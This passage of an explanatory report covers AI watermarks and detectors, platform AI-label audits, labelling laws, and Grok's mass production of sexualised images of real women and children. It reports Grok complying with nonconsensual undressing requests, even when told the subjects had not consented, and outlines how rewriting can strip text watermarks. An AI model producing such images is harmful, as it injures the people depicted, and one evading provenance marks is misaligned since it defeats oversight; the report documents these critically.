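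The intuition is that a prompt such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse" has a vast number of good answers, and a detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a tiny share of them. An attacker who alters the text enough, more or less at random but without making it worse, will therefore almost certainly reach an answer the detector does not flag.

Text systems come fairly close to meeting both assumptions, because judging a story is easier than writing one and language models can do both the judging and the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues removed three published text watermarks this way with little loss of quality. The assumptions are less realistic for a long technical answer whose mistakes the attacker cannot spot, or for a picture that has to keep showing the same face in the same place. The theorem also does not rule out marks that survive only a limited range of changes,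 such as cropping or light editing, and this is the kind of mark companies promise.

Someone who has a good unmarked model also has little reason to use it to rewrite a marked essay, since they could ask it for the essay directly. The proof makes it less likely that a watermark will catch a careful propagandist, but it has little bearing on the much larger number of people who copy and paste an answer.

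An attacker might also want to forge a mark, perhaps to make a genuine photograph look fake or to blame a company for a text its model never wrote. Anyone who obtained the company's key could do this. An outsider might also try to reverse-engineer the mark. Nemecek and colleagues note that using one permanent green list makes this easier, though it also makes the mark harder to edit away. Researchers have designed marks that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can create. Google and Anthropic chose methods in which detection requires the secret key, so they have to run the detectors themselves or closely control them.

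### Watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The company was responding to a European marking law but applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to Europe. Users cannot turn the watermark off. By December it covered Claude's newest models and many older ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, although a few older models may not carry it reliably under some developer settings.

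Some customers cancelled their subscriptions in response to the announcement. A program whose maker claimed it could remove the mark received more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although there was no published evidence that it worked. Critics complained both that the mark was useless because anyone could remove it and that nobody could escape it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that these complaints contradict each other and that the research supports neither, since the mark tends to survive light editing and disappear in a full rewrite.

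Nemecek and colleagues take the fear of surveillance more seriously. Anthropic says its watermark carries nothing that could identify a user, and the published SynthID-Text method carries no message. But a company could give each customer a different key, then identify the customer by checking which key detects the watermark in a text. An outsider could not tell whether customers had separate keys or shared one. Nemecek and colleagues report no evidence that Anthropic uses separate keys. They conclude that an independent auditor would have to inspect how the company manages its keys, and no organisation yet has that job.

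Few people can check a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some others. A student wrongly accused because of a detection would depend on the accuser or Anthropic for a second test.

OpenAI has been more cautious, describing text watermarking and detection in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* as early technologies with significant limitations. In October the company said it would begin watermarking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks, while developers elsewhere could choose to turn the watermark on. It limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

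### The public detector

Images, video and audio are easier to check. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced in October that Google was opening its SynthID Detector to everyone. Access had been limited to journalists, researchers and other testers. Users sign in and upload a file, and the website shows whether it contains the mark. The detector covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

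Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio since 2023. People make about a million checks a day through Google Search, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser. At that rate, a year of checks would be one for every 500 marked images and videos, so almost all marks will go unread unless social networks and other services look for them automatically. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector website's terms forbid bulk checking by software. Such limits make it harder for an attacker to study the detector by trial and error.

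Fact-checkers have used the mark to identify AI-generated pictures. In July 2026 a picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely before the fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) describes how the British charity traced a fake picture of the home secretary to OpenAI's tools in the same way. In both cases fact-checkers got firm evidence from the mark, but only after people had shared the picture.

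The way a user reaches the detector can introduce errors. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked the Gemini chatbot about an image the White House had posted. Gemini first reported that the image contained signs of Google's AI, but in a later test reported that it was not made with Google's AI. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Gemini could give contradictory answers about the same video within one conversation. These cases are strong evidence against relying on a chatbot to read the watermark, but weak evidence against the watermark itself, because a chatbot can misreport a correct result. The separate website avoids the chatbot step.

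### The five images Full Fact questioned

Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The simplest explanation is that the detector made mistakes. Google acknowledges in its guidance that the detector can, in very rare cases, find a mark in content that never had one. SynthID's image detector also relies on sample images to set its cut-off, and Dao and colleagues found that this approach can fail when new pictures differ from the sample. They calibrated another image watermark, Tree-Ring, on everyday photographs and then tested it on other kinds of picture, including chest X-rays. In the worst case, 40 percent of Tree-Ring's keys flagged too many unmarked images. They did not test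 SynthID's image mark, but a politician's photograph that has passed through a design program and two social networks may also differ from Google's samples.

It is also possible that someone did use AI on some of the images. The politician's assistant might have removed a lamppost from the background with a phone's editing feature and sent the picture on, and the politician would then deny in good faith that AI was involved. The detector's result, "made or edited with Google AI", would be correct, but many readers would take it to mean that the event never happened.

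Google's change to the detector suggests that the first explanation is right for at least some of the images, though the second may be right for others. Five cases also do not give an error rate. If half of the million daily checks involve unmarked files, and the detector is wrong about only one in a thousand of those, it would produce 500 false alarms a day. People are especially likely to check pictures of politicians, so some of the errors would soon attract attention.

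### What a result allows you to conclude

A positive result on an image is good evidence that a tool from one of the participating companies made or altered it. It does not show which parts are artificial, whether the scene is real, or whether anyone meant to deceive, and someone may have changed the file since. For text, a positive result from Claude's detector means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it does not distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. A positive result on a short passage, or on a kind of writing for which nobody has tested the detector, deserves more doubt, and an accusation of cheating needs other evidence.

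A negative result is much less informative. Imagine that a newspaper checks 100 suspicious pictures and that the detector gives no false alarms.

| Where the pictures came from | Number | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools that use SynthID | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Other AI tools | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Cameras, with no AI editing | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Of the 62 pictures with a negative result, 32 came from AI tools. A negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 70 percent to 52 percent, even though this detector finds 95 percent of the marks it looks for. Most of the remaining doubt comes from generators that never added a mark, so a better decoder would hardly reduce it.

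Even if the newspaper knew for certain that its copy of a picture had no SynthID mark, it would not know where the picture came from. The picture might have come from a camera, from a generator that does not use SynthID, from a participating company before it adopted the mark, or from a marked original that someone altered until the mark was gone. To show that a photograph is real, the newspaper needs other evidence, such as the original file, other pictures of the same event, or a witness.

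## AI labels on social media: the Indicator audits

People scrolling through Instagram won't run a suspicious picture through a detector, as a newspaper can, so technology companies promised that social networks would look for the hidden marks and tell viewers what came from AI. Anyone can test this promise by making a picture with an AI tool, posting it and seeing whether a label appears. Journalists ran three such tests between October 2025 and March 2026, and each time the platforms failed to label a large share of the AI content the journalists posted.

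### How a label is meant to reach a viewer

Most of these labels rely on Content Credentials, the signed file data defined by the C2PA standard. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) traces the project to 2021, when six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began working on it together. A label passes through four steps:

1. The generator attaches a record to the file naming the AI system that made it. The record includes a fingerprint calculated from the content, and the company signs it with a secret key.
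2. The user posts the file with the record still attached.
3. The platform reads the record, or finds a watermark, during the upload.
4. The platform shows a notice where viewers will see it.

If someone alters the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one in the record, and nobody can forge a new signature without the key. People often call the record tamperproof, which is true only in this narrow sense. Anyone can delete the whole record, and the picture then looks like any other file without one.

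Each step can fail. Some generators add no record. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI offered developers a version of its video generator Sora that added neither Content Credentials nor a visible logo. The record can also disappear before the content reaches the platform. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it stripped the metadata, as did cropping it. A watermark in the pixels is harder to lose, but a platform can read it only with the right detector.

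At the third step, the platform may not look for a record, or may look only for a different kind. At the fourth, it may find a record but not tell users. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

If each of the four steps worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a label would appear on only 41 percent of AI-generated posts.

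### One video on eight platforms

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms using their default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. Its notice read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in the description, which viewers see only if they click. All eight platforms removed the credentials, so viewers could not inspect them.

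One clip cannot show how often a platform fails, and some of the platforms had never promised to label video. TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard. The removal of the credentials is stronger evidence of a general problem, because it happened even on platforms owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA.

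### Indicator's two platform audits

Indicator ran a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

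Indicator's *AI labels* dates the second audit to 18 March 2026. Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Indicator found that labelling depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, used the audit to work out which marks each platform seemed to recognise. Google and OpenAI attach signed C2PA records, while Meta uses a simpler tag from IPTC's older photo metadata system.

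| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks it seemed to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | about 33% | not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | some of Meta's, but not C2PA records |

Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The two audits are only partly comparable, because a platform's score depends on which AI tools the auditors use to make the test posts. A platform that recognises only OpenAI's mark would score 30 percent if 30 of 100 test posts came from OpenAI and 50 percent if 50 did, with no change to its software. Pinterest's rise from 55 to 67 percent could be partly due to a different mix of tools.

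Google's generators were also adding C2PA records more consistently in March than in October, so a platform that already read those records would have labelled more of Google's pictures without changing anything.

TikTok's results are better evidence that a platform itself improved. In October it labelled none of the AI videos made with outside tools, and in March it labelled about a third of a sample made entirely with such tools. More consistent marking by Google may also explain some of that improvement, but by March TikTok must at least have been reading some other company's marks.

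### Failures of technology and failures of will

LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that Mantzarlis had made with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI must therefore have marked the files, the marks could survive an upload, and the three companies had working software to read them. This suggests that when other platforms didn't label the same files, it was because of their own choices. Instagram seems not to check for C2PA records at all, even though Meta helps run the coalition that promotes them.

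A fair comparison requires uploading the same file in the same way, because the device can affect the result. Some misses may therefore have a technical cause that isn't the platform's fault. But a platform that never checks for a C2PA record will miss it whatever device the user has.

LinkedIn and Pinterest, the two best-scoring platforms, each labelled about two-thirds of the content because each missed one of the three generators. LinkedIn could read Google's records and Pinterest could read Meta's tags, so a platform that used both of these existing methods would have recognised the marks of all three companies.

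The companies that make the generators share the blame. Google and OpenAI use different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one. Meta did not appear to attach C2PA records to images from its meta.ai site. IPTC recommends that every generator add both a C2PA record and the older tag. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC has an interest in companies adopting its tags, but the results from LinkedIn and Pinterest support his claim.

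Other failures are technical. Instagram could not have read a record that disappeared when someone saved the file, and no platform can detect a mark that a generator never added. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, so even if the large companies cooperated perfectly, they would mainly label content from people who weren't trying to hide its origin.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks labelling "is not the highest priority for platforms". This is probably largely because social networks earn money when people keep watching, and a label rarely gives anyone a reason to watch longer. A company can truthfully report that it has marked billions of files even if viewers never see the marks, which gives critics of optimisation-mode responses a clear example. Platforms could fix this fairly simply by displaying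 the marks they already receive, and a law could require them to.

### Testing the companies' own detectors

People who see no label can still check a file if the company behind the generator offers a detector. New requirements to provide such tools took effect in California and the European Union on 2 August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of 13 companies by Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the image company Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Indicator chose companies that appeared to have more than a million monthly users, the threshold in California's law.

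Seven of the 13 seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator. This is a poor result on an easy task, because a company controls both the mark and the software that detects it.

A company can fail to detect its own AI images even when it has good reason to succeed. Meta launched its Muse Image generator in July 2026 with a watermark called Content Seal, which it said would survive cropping. *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a Reuters test in which Meta's detector recognised all 40 original images but only 55 percent after journalists cropped them to a half or a third of their size. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal, according to the European Broadcasting Union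 (EBU, 2026). This looks like a failure of technology, unlike Instagram's disregard for C2PA records.

### What labels do to viewers

A label that reaches a viewer may still have little effect on what the viewer does. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Dilrukshi Gamage, Arosha Bandara and colleagues tested ten label designs on 911 people, with a control group that saw no labels. Labels made people significantly more likely to believe a post was AI-generated, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. Bandara told The Washington Post that the labels informed people, but people can share a video they know is fake because it's funny or suits their politics.

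Labels can also lower trust in true information. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024). Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. Participants tended to assume that AI had done all the work without supervision. For the same reason, people might lose trust in a photographer whose picture gets an AI label because she removed a speck of dust.

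Viewers who know that a platform labels AI-generated pictures may also assume that an unlabelled picture is real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-checking in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first study, with 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Their second study asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

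| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| No labels at all | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus "verified" labels on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

These figures show how patchy labelling could do harm. If a platform put warnings on a share *x* of false stories, and people reacted as in the second row, the average percentage of false stories they would consider sharing would be:

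*16.1x + 36.2(1 − x)*

The warnings would reduce sharing only if *x* were above about 32 percent. At Instagram's 14 percent in March 2026, the average would be 33.4 percent, higher than with no labels. At the 67 percent that LinkedIn and Pinterest achieved, it would be 22.7 percent.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast for AI labels. A notice that fact-checkers dispute a story is a stronger warning than a notice that AI made a picture, and people who rarely see labels may infer less from a missing one. But the calculation suggests that a platform can't assume a few labels are better than none. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at the Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that inconsistent labelling might have unexpected consequences for trust online.

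### The argument about false confidence

Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, objects more broadly that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. For example, the technology site Gizmodo used Google's AI tools to create a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace on a golf course. According to Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Google's Gemini chatbot said that Grimace had been added but the photo of the two men was real. That answer would have led a reader who doubted the whole picture to believe most of it.

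A camera that adds Content Credentials will correctly sign a photo of a screen as a photograph, even if the screen shows an AI-generated picture. The picture's watermark may also be lost, since EBU found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image in a photo of a screen.

The experiment by Pennycook and colleagues suggests a partial solution. When some true headlines were also labelled "verified", the unlabelled false ones lost their advantage, and people were slightly less willing to share them than when there were no labels. Readers could then tell that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines. A platform could similarly distinguish between pictures with an AI mark, pictures with a camera's signature and pictures of unknown origin.

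The reply doesn't fully answer Ziv, because viewers could still trust the camera's signature too much. It would help to say "recorded by a Nikon camera" instead of "genuine", because the signature can support a claim about the file but not about the scene.

In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta's head of European public policy warns that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and burden providers. The concern is reasonable, but Meta's platform labelled only one image in seven in Indicator's second audit, so its users are far from seeing too many labels.

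Telling viewers that content is fake does not remedy some harms. A fake sexual image hurts the person it depicts even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### What the law requires

Until recently, companies labelled AI content voluntarily. The EU, California and China now have laws on labelling, which differ most in what they require of platforms.

The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out the duties of two groups under the EU's AI Act. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial, using methods that are effective, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as this is technically feasible. "Deployers", who use AI professionally, must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless someone has reviewed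 it and takes editorial responsibility.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators on the market before that date until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The deadline passed only this week, so it is too early to know how many companies met it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer cannot rely on the generator's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools. It adds that the Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers either, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for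 certain AI systems* (2026) merely encourage them to preserve the marks.

Under the AI Act, a political party's press office that uses AI to make a realistic video of an opponent taking a bribe must label the video, but a supporter who makes the same video at home as a hobby and posts it need not. In both cases the company behind the generator must mark the file, but the platform may discard the mark and show viewers no label. The Act therefore requires least of platforms, where Indicator found the clearest unwillingness to act. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but it leaves them considerable choice over which measures to use.

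The EU's voluntary code of practice has the same gap. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has one section for providers of generators and another for deployers, who can use an optional EU icon as a label. The code generally asks providers for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This is sensible, since a watermark may survive when signed metadata does not. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers. TikTok, Pinterest and xAI were not on the list of signatories.

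California's AI Transparency Act has required large AI providers to offer a public detector since August 2026. A second state law, AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires large platforms to make information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available" to users starting in January 2027. It also forbids platforms from knowingly removing that information where keeping it is technically feasible. If the authorities enforce the law, Instagram will have to start looking for C2PA records.

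China went further in September 2025 by requiring platforms to check uploads and label AI content. If the file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the label must say so. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the label says that it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI, the label says that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. Platforms can use this last label for content from a generator that added no mark, but it relies on the platform's guess, so a genuine photograph can be labeled as suspected AI.

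## Grok's sexualised images: moderation added after release

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In the first days of 2026, Grok altered people's photographs on request and posted the results from its own X account. The pictures showed real women, and some children, undressed or in sexual poses. Viewers could tell from the account that AI had made the pictures, even without a label. Only moderation before posting could have protected the people shown. X tightened its limits after Grok had posted millions of images.

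### How the images spread

In late 2025 X built Grok's image editor into the social network. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a user could take a photo from someone else's post, have Grok alter it and share the result on X. Often a woman posted a picture of herself, a stranger replied by asking Grok to undress her, and Grok posted the altered picture underneath, where her friends and colleagues could see it.

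Such requests were already spreading when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot may have written the post, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew. Two days later, a European Commission spokesman called the output illegal and said Grok had produced such material before (Fortune, 2026). On 6 January, X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that four days of heavy traffic had brought the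 highest engagement in the company's history.

### How researchers estimated the scale

The first figures came on 5 January from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Guardian reported on a smaller sample collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published the largest estimates on 22 January.

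| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| Trinity College researcher | About 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
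| CCDH | A random 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

The New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked some of the results by hand. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it also covered men and children, and its definition of a sexualised image included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Both methods classified what a picture showed but could not establish whether the person in it had agreed to it. Some of the millions of images counted may therefore show people who altered their own photos, or people who do not exist.

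CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. It scaled this up to every image Grok had posted:

*101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000*

The estimate is based on only 101 cases, so sampling error could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly. Some of these images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

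For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### What testers found after each restriction

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still make them. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "an insult" to allow this for anyone willing to pay, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Popular AI points out that a paywall changes who can request an edit, but the tool still has to filter the requests.

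On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised further blocks in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name them. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikini images, though it still produced some similar pictures. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

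The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters tested the chatbot twice that month. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted photos of themselves and each other fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented.

| Dates | Requests | Images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
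| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

With so few requests, the fall could easily be due to chance. In 17 of the first 45 cases where Grok complied, reporters had told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context does not excuse Grok here, because the reporters supplied the context and Grok produced the pictures anyway.

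The test is weaker evidence about the country blocks, because X had not said which countries they covered. A London reporter obtained images of a colleague, but creating such images was not yet a crime in Britain.

Removing images after publication also worked badly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 percent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform.

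*Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, is suing xAI. She alleges that Grok posted sexualised pictures of her, some with her hijab removed, and that after she reported them, X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them. No court has ruled on her claims.

### Why hash matching misses new images

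Platforms can detect images already identified as abuse much more dependably. In *hash matching*, software turns a picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of codes for known images. The simplest hashes change completely when one pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Perceptual hashes record the rough pattern of the picture and can still match after resizing or compression. If each code is 64 ones and zeros, a shrunken copy might differ from the original in three places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32, so the software can treat codes that differ in only a few places as a match.

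The method suits child sexual abuse material because such images are illegal in most countries regardless of who shares them, so a platform does not have to ask about consent. Once staff at an authorised hotline, such as America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, have examined a picture, any company that has the picture's code can block it without anyone looking at it again. AI developers can get the codes from hotlines, although they are generally not allowed to hold the images, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection group Thorn.

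Grok made a new picture every time, so the picture's hash was not on any list. It made almost half a million images a day, too many for any hotline to examine before they appeared. Hash matching can still stop people from reposting a generated picture once a hotline has added its hash to a list.

Pictures of adults are harder to moderate because a photo of a woman in a bikini is lawful if she agreed to it but may be a crime if she did not. StopNCII, a British-run service, lets adults submit codes that identify intimate images of themselves, but a woman has to find the picture before she can submit its code.

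New images therefore require a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. Training one to detect child abuse material takes examples that most companies cannot legally keep. But xAI could more easily have filtered requests. A request to undress the person in a photograph is suspicious before any picture exists, and a company can train a filter to recognise such requests without abusive images. A strict filter would also refuse some harmless edits, such as a swimwear model's changes to her own pictures, but this seems a minor drawback.

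### What a developer could do earlier

In a paper presented in July, Kale and colleagues argue that child safety has to begin with the training data. Developers can avoid websites known to host abuse, compare their images with hash lists and run classifiers over the rest. Researchers have found abuse images in data used to train popular generators.

Removing those images may not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. To demonstrate this with harmless images, the team trained models on pictures of blond people without glasses and of other people with glasses. The models then produced pictures of blond people wearing glasses. A model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography might likewise produce abuse images. One precaution is to leave pornography out of the training data, but a company that wants to sell its generator partly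 on its ability to produce nudity has a reason to include it.

Deliberately generating child abuse images is illegal in the United States, even to test a model's safety before release, so developers test substitutes or avoid the subject. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run such tests under secure conditions. The ban did not apply to most of what Grok did, though. Any company could ask adult volunteers for photographs and check whether its chatbot would undress them, much as the Reuters reporters did.

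A company can also refuse to release a model until its safeguards work. This matters most for open models, which people can download and change. Kale and colleagues say these models produce most AI-generated abuse material, and a developer cannot filter requests once the model is public. xAI controlled Grok's image generator, so it could and did change the generator's behaviour within days.

Model cards should help outsiders see whether a developer took these steps. Kale and colleagues checked 14 widely used image and video generators and found public cards for nine. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed child abuse material. Grok Imagine, xAI's generator, had no card. A generator without a card may still have safeguards.

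Kale and colleagues warn that more detailed cards can also lead offenders to poorly protected models. They still want developers to disclose whether training data was filtered, and accept that badly drafted rules could produce vague answers. A developer could give the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as signatories of the EU's code for general-purpose models already do. Secrecy would have achieved little in Grok's case, since users learned what Grok would do by prompting it and coached each other in public.

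### Investigations, lawsuits and bans

The quickest changes to Grok came while several governments were threatening action. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, and the paywall followed three days later. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X announced wider limits on 14 January. This sequence suggests that government pressure worked, though victims and journalists were also pressing for change. Ofcom welcomed the new limits and kept its investigation open (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*).

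In February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, and a private exchange with a chatbot involves neither. X's January restrictions did not cover the standalone app either. From 6 February a separate law made it a crime to create such an image or ask for one, making the user liable. Britain's data protection regulator also opened an investigation into X and xAI.

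Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, shows no decision after nine months of investigation. Ofcom did find that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault that was not directly related to the reports about Grok and that X fixed immediately. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

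The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. The second Reuters test began the next day, and Grok still complied with two-thirds of the requests. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle read X's three risk assessment reports for *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) and found no mention of Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not announced a decision when her article appeared on 3 December.

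In the United States, a group of women brought a proposed class action against xAI over sexual deepfakes, and xAI tried to make them reveal their names. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a California judge refused to order this in July, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. The same month, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

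TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) describes a Minnesota law that banned apps and websites that let people make such images from 1 August, with fines of $500,000. xAI went to court to stop the law. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block it in September, although the US Justice Department had sided with xAI.

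Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, accusing X and xAI, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, of misleading consumers about their safeguards. The company told Silverman that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and was still testing and adjusting them (*Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026). Popular AI notes that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before they filed, so the protections may have improved without becoming reliable.

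The EU's ban on "nudification" systems took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The ban covers systems built for nudification and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general chatbot can fall under the second part, which makes safeguards a condition of sale. The ban has been enforced for only three days, which is too short to show any effect on Grok.

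### Weak filters or a business decision?

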